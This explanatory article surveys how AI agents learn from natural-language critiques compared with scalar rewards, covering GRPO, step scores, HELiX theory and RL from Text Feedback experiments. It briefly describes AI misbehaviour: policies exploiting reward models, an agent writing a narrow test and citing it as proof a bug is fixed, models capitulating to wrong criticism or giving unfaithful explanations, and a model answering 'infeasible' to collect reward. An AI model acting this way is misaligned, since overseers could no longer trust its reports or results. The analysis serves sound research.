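# Training AI agents with natural-language critique and Socratic questioning: which forms of feedback work and where they fall short

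## What is language feedback, and how does it differ from a reward?

Language feedback is an assessment of an AI system's work in words. It can be an explanation of why an answer is wrong, a suggested fix, or a question that reveals the error. Most training relies on signals that carry much less information, such as a pass or fail, or a vote for one answer over another. Language feedback became a practical alternative once language models could read comments on their work and act on them. Researchers now use it both to correct models during a task and to train them.

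Most of the systems discussed here are *agents*, models that act over one or more steps, observing the result of each action before taking the next. A coding agent opens files, edits them, runs the program and edits again. The agent is built on a large language model, a network that takes in text and assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of one). Those probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of adjustable numbers. The weights determine the agent's *policy*, the rule that gives the probability of each output for each input. Training changes the policy by adjusting the weights.

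### How developers train a model after its first training on text

A language model first learns to predict the next token across an enormous body of text. The resulting base model continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the example of a base model that continues "What is the capital of France?" with "What is the capital of Germany?" Developers then make the model useful through post-training, which combines three methods.

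One way to train a model is imitation, or supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect prompts with good responses and adjust the weights to make the model more likely to produce those responses, token by token. Models learn to answer prompts mainly through this training.

In preference tuning, a person or a model picks the better of two responses to the same prompt. Developers often train a separate reward model to give responses numerical scores that predict these choices, then adjust the policy so that its responses score well. The method suits qualities like tone and helpfulness, which have no answer key. However, the reward model only approximates what people want, and a policy optimised hard against it can exploit its errors.

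In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model tries a task without an example answer to copy and receives a *scalar reward*, which is feedback reduced to one number. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Developers use this method heavily on *verifiable tasks*, whose answers a program can check, such as a sum or a piece of code with tests. The reward is typically 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.

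A common algorithm for this is GRPO (group relative policy optimisation). The model makes a group of attempts at the same prompt, and each attempt's "advantage" is its reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more probable and those with a negative advantage less probable. If two attempts out of eight pass, each pass gets an advantage of about +1.7 and each failure about −0.6.

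Verma (2026) says in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book on reinforcement learning, that imitation teaches form, preference tuning teaches taste, and verifiable rewards teach judgment. Actual recipes have become more elaborate and vary a good deal between labs. The November 2026 version of Lambert's book describes developers who train several specialist models by reinforcement learning and then merge their skills into one model. None of these methods requires anyone to explain what was wrong with an answer.

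### One failed patch, reported six ways

*ExecCritic* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) follows a coding agent through a small repair to Django, a Python web framework. The repaired code had to raise an error if an argument called `real_apps` had the wrong type. The agent's first patch checked the type only when `real_apps` was "truthy", meaning that Python treats it as true in a condition. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch skipped the check and failed a test that expected an error. Changing the condition to `if real_apps is not None` made the test pass.

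The bug, the failed test and the fix are real. The wording below is illustrative.

| Form of feedback | The same failure in that form |
| --- | --- |
| Scalar reward | 0 |
| Preference | Patch B is better than this patch. |
| Score for each step | Found the right function: +1. Added a type check: +1. Put the check behind `if real_apps`: −1. |
| Critique | The type check runs only when `real_apps` is truthy. An empty list isn't, so it never reaches the assertion. Compare with `None` instead. |
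| Corrected patch | `if real_apps is not None:`, followed by the type check |
| Socratic question | Which values of `real_apps` would never reach your check? |

*SWE-Master* (2026), a training recipe for coding agents, gives a patch a reward of 1 if it passes all the required tests and 0 otherwise. Some of those tests fail before the repair and should pass after it, while others already pass and check that existing behaviour still works. A patch that is missing just one condition therefore gets the same 0 as a patch that breaks the whole program.

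GRPO makes the problem worse. If every patch in a group fails, all the advantages are zero and the agent learns nothing from that bug (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, *CodeLift*, 2026). According to Lambert, many developers respond by keeping only the problems that the starting model solves 20 to 80 per cent of the time. When an attempt does get a non-zero advantage, GRPO applies it equally to every token, as *FIPO* (2026) notes, so the steps that found the right function are penalised as much as the faulty condition.

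When Xu and colleagues scored patches by the fraction of tests passed, the agent's performance collapsed during training. Most tests in a typical suite check behaviour that already works, so a patch can score well by changing very little, and many trivial tests can outweigh the one that matters. Their method instead treats tests that always pass and fail together as a single group, and gives more weight to groups that fewer of the current patches pass. It also scores the code at intermediate points, when the agent stops to run its own tests.

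They trained a 30-billion-parameter model and measured the share of real software issues it solved per attempt on SWE-bench Verified, a standard benchmark. It solved 26.0 per cent before training, 34.6 per cent after training on all-or-nothing rewards and 38.3 per cent after training with the new scoring, which still gave the reward as a number. Better numerical rewards can evidently recover some of the information that a bare 0 loses, so a fair trial of critiques would compare them with rewards of this quality as well as with a 0.

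A preference gives the agent a direction for improvement but doesn't isolate the difference that mattered. Patch B may also be shorter or have tidier comments, so the agent has to infer from many such comparisons which of these differences counted.

Scores for individual steps fall between a reward and a critique. A process reward model produces these scores, usually by labelling each step of an attempt as correct (+1), neutral (0) or incorrect (−1). An outcome reward model scores only whether the final answer is right, so it misses reasoning errors in attempts that still reach the right answer. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey by Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026), reports that step scores lead to substantially better results than outcome scores because they assign credit and blame more precisely. However, the labels are expensive, and in some domains it is hard to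 tell whether an intermediate step is right.

Step scores also leave out what went wrong and how to fix it, an objection made in Stanford AI Lab's *RL Throws Away Almost Everything Evaluators Have to Say*. In the Django case, the −1 shows that the condition is wrong, but the agent must work out for itself that empty lists cause the problem.

A *critique* is written feedback that identifies what is wrong with an attempt, where or why, and sometimes how to fix it. A *revision* is a new attempt made after reading a critique. The critique in the table gives the cause of the failure, which also applies anywhere else the agent confuses "empty" with "absent". The corrected patch contains only the repair, so an agent could copy it and repeat the mistake in the next file.

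Researchers use the term *Socratic questioning* for several different procedures. Here it means asking open questions that lead the agent to find an error or a reason without being told it. This demands more of the agent, and if it can't come up with the empty list, the question has been of little use.

Language feedback also has drawbacks. An optimiser can work directly on a number but not on a sentence, and *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (2026) starts from this difficulty. The agent also has to interpret the feedback correctly. In *Constraint Tree Exploration for Learning from Language Feedback*, Li, Jiang and Li (2026) study comments that point to a requirement the agent has violated. Misreading such a comment can lead the agent to rule out valid solutions, so their method treats each interpretation as a hypothesis and commits to it only if repeated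 tests don't contradict it. On one task, a version of this method succeeded 73 per cent of the time with at most 20 evaluated outputs, against 42 per cent at best for ordinary prompting. Both had the same feedback available, so the gap came from how they used it.

### Feedback for one conversation and feedback that lasts

Suppose the agent reads the critique, revises its patch and passes. The next day it meets a similar bug in a new conversation. Whether the old critique helps depends on what happened to it in between. Tayal and colleagues therefore classify the uses of language by when the words take effect and what they modify.

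Language can define the task before the agent acts, steer the current attempt, or be used in training. Steering an attempt leaves the weights unchanged and its effect normally ends with the episode, while training changes the weights and therefore every later interaction. Fixing a single bug can involve all three. The bug report sets the goal, error messages and test output guide the agent's edits to its patch, and developers later fine-tune the model on the successful and failed attempts. The survey classifies language by timing rather than by speaker because the same sentence can have quite different effects depending on when the agent gets it.

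The survey orders training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep. Some train the model on whole critiques. Others use a verbal judgment only to choose which attempts the model will imitate, or reduce it to a score for each step. Preference tuning keeps the least, a single number.

*Feedback uptake* is how well a model turns a correct critique into a correct next attempt. *Internalising feedback* means changing the weights so that the model does better on its first attempt, without a critique. The two are easy to confuse, but an agent could be good at one and poor at the other. *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback* uses reinforcement learning to improve uptake, so the training permanently changes the weights, but its aim is to make the model better at using comments within a conversation.

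Stored text also blurs the boundary. An agent can save a critique to a file and consult it later without any change to its weights. Stanford AI Lab considers this promising because changing the weights can overwrite earlier learning, while new text adds to what is already stored. The survey is more cautious because a bad lesson, once saved, keeps causing errors.

### Who gives the feedback

The model that attempts the task is the *student*, and the person or model that gives it feedback is the *teacher*. People can supply every form of feedback in the table, but their time is expensive, especially when they label individual steps.

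Compilers and test suites also provide feedback as text, in the form of error messages and traces. This text accurately reports what happened when the code ran, but the agent may still blame the wrong cause. The feedback also depends on who writes the tests. Tao and colleagues kept the repairing agent fixed and changed only the source of its tests. With no tests, it resolved 61.2 per cent of the issues in SWE-bench Verified. Tests written by the same underlying model, before any special training, lowered this to 57.3 per cent, while tests from a stronger model, GPT-5.6-sol, raised it to 65.3 per cent. Feedback from running code can therefore do harm if the tests check for the wrong behaviour. Training the test-writer and the repairer separately brought the pair to 72.6 per cent, though part of the gain came from extra computation.

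Another model can act as the teacher. A *critic model* is one that developers use or train to write critiques. Teachers often have *privileged information*, which the student doesn't see, such as the reference solution. This makes their comments more reliable, but they may give away the answer. In *Improving Interactive In-Context Learning from Natural Language Feedback*, the teacher had the solution but was instructed not to reveal it, and it gave the answer away in less than 1 per cent of cases.

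Finally, in *self-critique*, a model criticises its own work. This needs no outside help, but Tayal and colleagues report that self-correction degrades when the critic shares the blind spots of whoever produced the answer. An agent that didn't think of empty lists while writing the patch may well not think of them while reviewing it.

### Doing better and explaining better

An agent that fails, reads a critique and then succeeds might have succeeded on a second try without the critique. A careful experiment therefore includes a *retry baseline*, in which the model tries again without feedback. It also matters whether the experiment measures improvement in the revision or in the first attempt at a new task.

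The other question is whether the agent reasons better or only explains itself more acceptably. A *judge*, the person or model that decides whether to accept an answer or an argument, may have little evidence except the explanation. Training that rewards acceptance could then improve the explanation without improving the reasoning. *Faithfulness* is the degree to which a model's stated reasoning reflects what produced its answer. Training on critiques may also encourage *capitulation*, in which a model gives up a correct answer because someone objected to it. The survey warns that models can learn to follow criticism even when it is wrong.

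Automatic checks help with both questions but don't fully answer either. Tao and colleagues describe an agent that overlooks the empty list, fixes the ordinary case, and then writes a test that covers only the ordinary case. The patch passes the test, but the bug remains. The agent could then give a clear, sincere-sounding explanation of why the bug is gone and cite the passing test as evidence.

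## How much more can a critique teach than a score?

The critique of the Django patch contains more information than a 0, but this alone doesn't show how much faster an agent could learn from it. Xu, Nie and colleagues (2026) studied this question mathematically in *Formalizing Learning from Language Feedback with Provable Guarantees*. In their model, each action earns a reward that the agent never sees, so it must learn from comments alone. They prove that comments can make some problems exponentially easier, and they state the assumptions behind their guarantees.

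### Ruling out what the comments contradict

In each round the agent chooses an action, such as recommending a film, from a finite set and receives a comment. The action also earns a hidden reward between 0 and 1. The agent's *regret* is the total reward it has missed by not choosing the best action every time. If regret grows more slowly than the number of rounds, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero.

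The agent works with a set of hypotheses, each a text description of the problem detailed enough to determine the reward for every action and the comments that action would receive. A hypothesis about a film-lover might begin by saying that they like recent fantasy films. The agent can work out which rewards a hypothesis implies, but it doesn't need to model how the critic would word a comment.

A *hypothesis verifier* takes an action, the comment on it and a hypothesis, and returns 0 if they are consistent or a penalty of up to 1 if they aren't. Xu, Nie and colleagues compare it to a unit test, because a hypothesis that passes may still be false. In their example, a coin's chance of landing heads is 0, 0.1 or 0.5. The agent calls heads and gets the comment "match". A coin that never lands heads couldn't have matched, so the verifier rejects 0 and keeps the other two. A score of 1 with no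 comment would have been just as informative. A comment adding that the coin seems to favour tails would also count against 0.5.

The number of comments an agent needs depends on how much each one reveals about the rewards of other actions. The *transfer eluder dimension* measures this. It is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which each new action's reward is still uncertain, meaning that two hypotheses fit all the earlier comments but imply clearly different rewards for that action. When the dimension is small, comments on a few actions are enough to determine the rewards of all the others.

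The exact definition uses a tolerance ε. Two hypotheses are close on a set of actions if the verifier can barely tell their comments on those actions apart, with a total excess penalty of at most ε². A new action depends on earlier actions if any two hypotheses that are close on the earlier actions give the new one rewards within ε of each other. The dimension is the length of the longest sequence in which no action depends on its predecessors, for some tolerance of at least ε. Russo and Van Roy's older eluder dimension, from 2013, has the same form but compares hypotheses by past rewards. Xu, Nie and colleagues prove that if the verifier can separate any two hypotheses that differ in reward, the new dimension is no larger than the old one, up to a rescaling of the penalty.

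### A hidden solution of five steps

Suppose a maths problem has one correct solution of five steps, with 10 options for each step, so there are 10⁵ (100,000) possible solutions. An attempt scores 1 if all five steps are right and 0 otherwise. The table gives the order of magnitude of the dimension for four kinds of feedback, where *L* is the number of steps.

| Feedback on a failed attempt | General form with 10 options | 5 steps | 10 steps |
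| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Fail" | 10^*L* | 100,000 | 10 billion |
| Position of the first wrong step | 10 × *L* | 50 | 100 |
| Position and correction of the first wrong step | *L* | 5 | 10 |
| The whole solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If an agent has 100,000 possible solutions, a bare "fail" eliminates only the one it just tried. It gives no information about the others, so the agent must try them one at a time.

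If the teacher adds that step 1 is the first wrong step, the agent can rule out all 10,000 solutions that begin with the same option. With this kind of feedback, the agent can settle each step before moving to the next, so it has only 50 options to consider, ten at each of five steps. It fails at most 45 times, because after nine wrong options at a step only one remains.

A correction tells the agent the right step, so it no longer has to search for it. Each failure supplies at least one correct step, so five failures are enough to learn a five-step problem, whether each step has ten options or a thousand. If the teacher shows the whole solution, one attempt is enough.

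Li and colleagues tested a related prediction on a version of the code-breaking game Mastermind. Their theory treats the task as a search for a few true requirements among many candidates. It predicts that the number of candidates an agent must test grows with the number available, unless comments sometimes name a violated requirement. The number of tests should then depend on the number of true requirements divided by the chance that a comment names a missing one. They kept three true requirements and raised the number of candidates from 9 to 60. When comments didn't name requirements, the average number of candidates their agent had to test rose from 9 to 51, and its success rate fell from 100 to 74 per cent. When comments did, the average rose from 4 to 18 and success stayed at 99 per cent or above. Naming the violated requirement clearly helped, but the number of tests still grew with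 the number of candidates, which the theory predicts only if comments also became less likely to name a missing requirement.

Numbers can also provide this kind of feedback. The position of the first mistake is a number. In another example from Xu, Nie and colleagues, the solution is a string of *L* binary digits and the teacher marks each digit right or wrong. The dimension is 1, because a wrong 0 must be a 1, while an agent with only pass or fail faces 2^*L* possibilities. Those marks are step scores, like those from a process reward model. Even in the puzzle with ten options, marking all five steps would limit the agent to nine failures, because it could test a new option at every unsolved position at once. The theory therefore supports informative feedback, which numbers can sometimes provide. Language matters most for information that is hard to express as a score, such as the advice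 to compare `real_apps` with `None`.

### HELiX, an algorithm that learns from comments

Xu, Nie and colleagues also designed an algorithm, HELiX, that learns in this setting. In each round it discards the hypotheses that fit the comments clearly worse than the best one does. If a single action is best under every remaining hypothesis, HELiX takes it. Otherwise it picks the hypothesis with the highest predicted reward and takes the best action under it. The reward may be as high as predicted, and if it isn't, the comment should help to eliminate the hypothesis.

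Over *T* rounds, HELiX's regret is at most on the order of *T*^(3/4) × (log *N*)^(1/4) × √*d*, ignoring further logarithmic factors. Here *d* is the transfer eluder dimension and *N* is roughly the number of hypotheses the verifier distinguishes. Running HELiX for 16 times as many rounds multiplies this bound by 8, which halves the bound on average regret per round. If the verifier uses squared error, the bound grows with *T* only as √*T*, the usual rate for learning from rewards.

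This is an upper limit on regret with no matching lower limit, so a large dimension doesn't prove that a problem is hard. If a teacher names the best action and the rewards of the other actions could be anything, the dimension is infinite, yet HELiX needs only one comment. In the five-step puzzle, though, the gap between 100,000 and 50 reflects a real difference in difficulty. An agent told only pass or fail would have to try about half of all possible solutions on average, whatever algorithm it used.

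The practical version of HELiX replaces the mathematics with prompts. A language model writes several hypotheses, each with a suggested action, and then scores every action under every hypothesis. Xu, Nie and colleagues tested this on two games with Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2, a 2024 model. In Battleship, the agent had 20 shots to find and sink three ships. After each shot, it received the result, hit or miss, and a map of earlier shots. In Minesweeper, it had 20 moves to uncover the safe squares, and it saw the partly revealed board after each move. The researchers measured progress in points that the agent couldn't see. As a baseline, the same model wrote one line of reasoning and acted on it.

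HELiX collected more points than the baseline in both games, and more than a version that explored optimistically but never checked for an action that all hypotheses favoured. Every agent received the same kind of feedback, so the results show the value of considering several hypotheses at once but don't compare comments with scores. HELiX does more computation per move than the baseline, which may account for some of its lead.

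### When success is rare

HELiX does not change the model's weights, but *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) makes a separate argument about training, which does. Reinforcement learning estimates a gradient, which lists how a small change to each weight would affect the expected reward. In the simplest method, each attempt contributes its reward multiplied by the change that would make the attempt more likely, so an attempt with a reward of 0 contributes nothing.

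Suppose the model passes 1 per cent of the time. For any component, the signal-to-noise ratio is the average contribution divided by the typical size of the fluctuations. It can't exceed the square root of the pass rate, so here it is at most a tenth. Averaging over *n* attempts improves the ratio by a factor of √*n*, so the model needs on the order of 100 attempts to learn even whether one component is positive or negative. Counting successes leads to a similar estimate, since 100 attempts have a 37 per cent chance of containing none at all.

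GRPO can learn from failed attempts, but not when every attempt in a group fails. At a 1 per cent pass rate, this happens in 92 per cent of groups of eight. The estimate of 100 attempts falls to 5 at a pass rate of 20 per cent, which according to Lambert is the bottom of the range that many developers select for. The argument is therefore strongest for problems that the model almost never solves.

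A critique can accompany all 99 failures as well as the one success. Song and colleagues use this to train the model either to predict the critiques or to reproduce its own revised answers without seeing the critiques. In their theory, which covers the first method, rewards have a second weakness because successful attempts may be informative about only a few of the directions in which the model's internal representation could change. Predicting critiques can change it in the other directions too.

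The proof applies to a simplified model early in training, when all attempts still come from the original policy, and it assumes that the critiques vary enough to cover the neglected directions. It shows that the representation moves, but the paper states explicitly that it does not prove any gain in reward. Part of the movement in the formula comes from the variability of the updates and would also occur in a random walk. The rest comes from a systematic difference between the critiques the model predicts and the ones it receives. Neither part depends on whether the critiques are correct, so the practical value of the result depends on the quality of the teacher.

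### What happens when the assumptions fail

The guarantees for HELiX require unbiased feedback. Individual comments may be wrong, but on average the true hypothesis must fit them at least as well as any other. A teacher who consistently makes the same mistake breaks this condition. Suppose the teacher in the five-step puzzle keeps naming step 3 as the first error when the first error is in step 2. The agent will keep the bad second step and discard the true solution, because it would expect a different comment if that solution were true. HELiX never restores a discarded hypothesis, so later comments can't correct the mistake.

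Li and colleagues measured a version of this problem in film recommendation. With a probability of one half, they replaced the requirement named in a comment with a wrong one of the same type, such as the wrong decade. An agent that immediately accepted every named requirement succeeded 8 per cent of the time, down from 23 per cent when the requirements were correct. The success rate of their own method, which tests a requirement before adopting it, fell from 90 to 60 per cent. Testing did help, but it relied on a separate component that could still recognise when a comment contradicted the requirement under test.

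That component, like the hypothesis verifier in HELiX, has to interpret the comments correctly. Li and colleagues normally used hand-written rules for this. When they used a language model instead, in a version of their method that had no named requirements to guide it, the share of runs that found an acceptable recommendation fell from 57 to 21 per cent. Hand-written rules were possible because the tasks were controlled, but interpreting free-form comments on an essay or a large program would usually require a model.

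Small errors of interpretation also weaken the mathematical guarantee. According to Xu, Nie and colleagues, an average verifier error of Δ adds a loss on the order of √Δ in every round, so an error of 0.01 could add around 0.1 per round. Errors in judging what a hypothesis would reward add a loss of up to twice their size in each round. With either kind of error, the guarantee no longer implies that the average loss goes to zero.

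The truth must also be among the agent's hypotheses. Suppose the correct fourth step is missing from the agent's ten options. If the agent is told only pass or fail, it tries all 100,000 solutions and never succeeds. If it is told where its first mistake is, it reaches step 4 much sooner but gets stuck there. A correction could help by supplying the missing option, though the theorems don't cover that case. An agent repairing the Django patch would have the same problem if it never considered empty lists.

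Xu, Nie and colleagues checked this in practice by going through ten Battleship games by hand, and found the true hypothesis among the model's candidates in about 96 per cent of steps. That is encouraging, but the theory requires a hypothesis to determine the reward of every shot, and hypotheses in the practical version can be vague. One of the paper's examples, to fire along the edge of the map, leaves the positions of the ships open.

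An agent that identifies every requirement must still be able to satisfy them all together. Li and colleagues tested this with two language models on travel planning. Qwen3-4B identified all the user's requirements in 84 per cent of cases, but its final plans passed every check in only 16 per cent. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the figures were 86 and 90 per cent. The theory assumes that an agent can find the best action under a hypothesis, but most of the weaker model's failures occurred at this step.

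Comments can also be honest and clear but of little use. *Provable Interactive Learning with Hindsight Instruction Feedback* (Misra, Pacchiano and Schapire, 2024) studies a teacher who responds to each answer by naming an instruction that it would suit. The paper constructs a case in which one answer is slightly better than the others for a given instruction, while the comments on all the others look alike. With *K* possible answers and *T* rounds, any algorithm's regret (the total reward it loses by not always giving the best answer) is then at least of the order of √(*KT*) in some such case, so regret keeps growing with the number of answers. Feedback reduces the number of attempts needed when it also gives the agent information about answers it hasn't tried. For example, identifying a wrong first step rules out every solution that begins the same way.

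### From one problem to the next

The HELiX results concern learning within a conversation, and the five-step puzzle has a single solution that never changes. Neither shows how well a model can internalise feedback for use on new problems. Tayal and colleagues report that formal guarantees are lacking and that it is unclear when verbal feedback reduces the number of attempts or produces a better policy. As one approach, they suggest treating the critic as a source with a limited error rate. Researchers could estimate that rate from benchmarks and use it to bound the number of attempts.

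A theoretical result also suggests that the gains in training will be smaller than the drop from 100,000 to 50. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) proves that, if the data have good coverage, learning from rewards for final outcomes needs no more data than learning from rewards for individual steps, apart from factors that grow polynomially with the number of steps. Good coverage means roughly that the data include enough examples of the choices a good policy would make, in the situations where it would make them.

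An agent that guesses at random in the five-step puzzle doesn't have such data, since it gets the first four steps right only once in 10,000 attempts. A pretrained model may have a much better chance. If it gets each step right 80 per cent of the time, it solves the whole problem in about a third of its attempts, and pass or fail becomes a workable signal. The exponential advantage therefore applies only to searches that start with almost no chance of success.

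In the puzzle, no feedback is more useful than seeing the solution, but that ranking can also change. In *The Role of Feedback Alignment in Self-Distillation*, Kara and Ersoy (2026) trained a model to reproduce, without extra information, the improved answers it had given with that information. Critiques that followed the model's own reasoning step by step led to accuracy 5.27 percentage points higher than reference solutions did, and 16.11 points higher than GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward. Their analysis of individual tokens suggests this is because the critiques changed the model's behaviour only where its reasoning had failed. A reference solution may follow a different route, so training on it can also alter steps that were already right.

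## How does a critique change a model's weights?

A critique such as "compare with `None` instead" describes a fix in words, so researchers have to convert it into a training target or a numerical signal before it can change a model's weights. Some train the model to reproduce the revision that the critique led to. Others train it to predict the critique, or use the critique to rescore each token of the original attempt. The model gets no critique during testing, so training has to improve its first attempt.

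### Imitating the revision

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, set the pattern with a method now called imitation learning from language feedback. The task was to summarise Reddit posts, in five steps:

1. InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 tuned to follow instructions, wrote a summary of a post.
2. A person wrote a critique of the summary.
3. InstructGPT read the post, the summary and the critique, and wrote 20 revisions.
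4. A program picked the revision whose meaning was closest to that of the critique, on the theory that critiques often describe the ideal text.
5. The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 to write the chosen revision when given only the post.

Only the last step, ordinary supervised fine-tuning, changes the model's weights. The training prompt leaves out the critique, so the critique affects the weights only by improving the text the model is trained to produce.

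The researchers used only 100 critiques. Evaluators preferred the trained model's summaries to those written by Reddit users 51 per cent of the time, compared with 44 per cent for GPT-3 fine-tuned on the uncorrected first summaries. With 100 test posts, the standard error is about 5 points, so this gap is only suggestive. There is better evidence that the revisions followed the critiques, because they included points from the critique 72 per cent of the time, compared with 15 per cent when the model revised without seeing it.

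A larger study, Scheurer, Campos and colleagues' *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), collected 5,000 critiques and found a weakness in the fourth step. Choosing the revision closest in meaning to the critique was no better than choosing at random. The researchers instead asked a language model whether each revision incorporated the feedback, and evaluators preferred its choice to a random one 56 per cent of the time. They preferred the longest revision to a random one 65 per cent of the time, which suggests that the model was not a good judge of revisions.

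Programs are easier to select because tests can check whether they work. *Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) applied the method to CodeGen-Mono, a 6.1-billion-parameter model, and MBPP, a benchmark of 974 beginners' Python problems. The model wrote 30 programs for each problem. When all 30 failed, people critiqued one of them. Only 2 per cent of the revisions the model wrote using these critiques passed the tests. The researchers therefore trained a separate copy to revise, using 44 repairs written by people. This copy found a working program for 61 per cent of another 128 problems, giving the researchers 78 programs to train on.

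Fine-tuning on those 78 programs raised the share of test problems that the model solved on its first try from 26 to 36 per cent. The paper's abstract gives the rise as 22 to 36 per cent, but 22 per cent is the score after fine-tuning on MBPP's own solutions, which made the model worse than it was before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning on repairs written by people gave 33 per cent. The test set had only 100 problems, so the 3-point lead over human repairs could easily be due to chance.

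The preprint of this study, *Improving Code Generation by Training with Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2023), offers a possible explanation for why correct solutions would make a model worse. More of MBPP's solutions than of the repaired programs were very improbable under the original model. The researchers suggest that a repaired version of the model's own program is easier to learn from because it requires a smaller change to the weights. Kara and Ersoy later found that critiques of a model's own reasoning worked better than reference solutions, which is consistent with this explanation.

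As a control, the researchers behind the preprint also shuffled the critiques so that each program came with a comment on a different program. The share of problems with at least one passing revision in ten tries fell from 13.8 to 4.0 per cent, so the model was evidently using the content of the critiques at least some of the time.

With this method, however, if the critique is sound but the revision fails, the model learns nothing from either. The method also needs a revising model that can follow criticism, and in 2022 few could. When asked to delete a few specified words from a sentence, the largest GPT-3 model (175 billion parameters) got the result exactly right 38.5 per cent of the time, and a 6.7-billion-parameter version did so 8.7 per cent of the time.

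### Why rewarding the revision isn't enough

Another option is multi-turn reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a task, reads a critique and revises its answer, and training rewards both the first answer and the revision. The critiques could plausibly improve the model's first attempts as well as its revisions.

Song and colleagues found that a critique mostly doesn't change a model's weights. The reward for a good revision makes that revision more probable when the prompt contains the problem, the failed attempt and the critique, but at test time the prompt contains only the problem. In the Django case, the agent could learn to write `is not None` when a critique mentions empty lists and still mishandle them when there is no critique. The objective also doesn't require the model to use the critique, since it would be equally well defined if the critiques were gibberish.

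A model uses the same weights for first attempts and revisions, so learning to revise can improve its first attempts, but it doesn't do so reliably. In Knights and Knaves, a logic puzzle about who is lying, ordinary GRPO on single attempts brought first-attempt accuracy to 37.3 per cent, while multi-turn GRPO with critiques brought it to 35.2 per cent. In Shortest Path, which asks for a route through a grid, both methods reached about 38 per cent. But in Binary Matrix, where the model must work out each cell's distance to the nearest zero, multi-turn training raised first-attempt accuracy from 12.5 to 95.0 per cent.

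### Training the first attempt on the revision

Song and colleagues' RL from Text Feedback framework adds one of two objectives to multi-turn GRPO. The first is *self-distillation*, in which a student model learns to reproduce the outputs of a teacher, which is the same model with a critique in its prompt.

The model attempts a problem *x*, reads the critique and writes a revision *y*. Training then adjusts the probability of *y* given *x* alone, as if the model had written the revision at the first attempt. The size and direction of the adjustment depend on

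advantage = *R*(*y*) − *b*

where *R*(*y*) is the revision's reward, 1 or 0, and *b* is a baseline. Leaving out the baseline gives a method close to imitation learning from language feedback, because correct revisions then count fully and wrong ones not at all.

The usual choice for *b*, as in GRPO, is the average reward of the group, in this case the group of revisions. With this choice, better critiques can teach the model less, because they make it more likely that every revision in a group succeeds. If each revision has a 90 per cent chance of success, all eight in a group of eight will succeed with probability 0.9⁸, or about 43 per cent. The average is then 1 and every advantage is 0, so the eight correct answers do nothing to improve the model's first attempt.

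Song and colleagues instead set *b* to the average reward of the *first attempts*. If two of the eight first attempts passed, *b* is 0.25. Each correct revision then gets an advantage of 0.75, even when all eight revisions are correct, and each failed revision gets −0.25. The advantage of a correct revision falls to zero only when every first attempt passed.

The revisions come from a model that has seen the critique, but the update applies to the model without it, which creates a statistical mismatch. The standard correction multiplies each update by the revision's probability without the critique, divided by its probability with the critique. Small differences at each token compound over a long answer. On AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the two probabilities typically differed by a factor of about 10⁶². Ratios that extreme make training useless, so the researchers dropped the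 correction and accepted some bias.

Their experiments on Knights and Knaves and on mathematics support both choices. Versions that kept the correction were unstable, even with limits on its size. The average of the first attempts worked better as a baseline than the group average of the revisions, and imitating only the correct revisions did worse than either.

### Predicting the critique

The other objective trains the model to predict the teacher's critique, token by token, from the problem and the model's own attempt. Every failed attempt with a critique supplies training text, whether or not the revision succeeds.

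Learning to predict critiques of its mistakes can help a model avoid making them. Adding critique prediction to multi-turn GRPO raised first-attempt accuracy on Knights and Knaves from 35.2 to 88.0 per cent, with the same kind of critiques available in both conditions. The theoretical case is weaker, because the theory describes how critique prediction changes a model's representation but doesn't guarantee a higher reward.

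A model trained this way can also criticise its own answers when no teacher is available. Song and colleagues let such a model do this for up to five rounds. It improved more than models that had learned from rewards alone, but the gains levelled off after a few rounds.

### What RL from Text Feedback achieved

The student in these experiments was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and the teacher was Qwen3-235B, a much larger model. The teacher was prompted to analyze the student's solution, write a critique of under 200 words with actionable hints, and end with a verdict of correct or incorrect. The table gives first-attempt results without critiques. For the mathematics scores, the student was trained on DAPO, a set of 17,000 competition problems.

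| Task | Before training | GRPO, single attempt | GRPO, multi-turn | With self-distillation | With critique prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Knights and Knaves (%) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 35.2 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Binary Matrix (%) | 0.1 | 12.5 | 95.0 | 97.6 | 97.8 |
| Shortest Path (%) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 38.4 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 (%) | 37.6 | 52.6 | 52.3 | 54.8 | 56.7 |
| AIME24 (%) | 2.5 | 5.8 | 2.5 | 8.8 | 8.3 |
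| LitBench, stories (1–10) | 4.20 | 6.83 | 6.41 | 8.80 | 8.40 |
| WritingBench, varied writing (1–10) | 5.71 | 5.92 | 6.29 | 6.71 | 6.39 |

The gains on two of the puzzles are very large. In mathematics, they are only 2 to 4 points over ordinary GRPO on MATH500, and 3 points on AIME24 amounts to one problem. Training on DeepMath, a larger and harder set, gave a somewhat bigger gain on MATH500, from 55.8 to 63.6 per cent with critique prediction. Song and colleagues attribute the difference between puzzles and mathematics to how closely the training tasks resemble the test. A program generated all the puzzles in the same way, whereas the mathematics tests came from different collections than the training problems.

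On the Shortest Path task, a critique can give the model information about the route that a score can't. Under ordinary GRPO, the model got stuck answering "infeasible" to every grid. It earned some reward because that answer is right whenever no path exists, and it couldn't learn a route from the 0 it got on the other grids. In one example from the paper, the model found the path in its revision after receiving a critique that it could in fact move down from the second cell.

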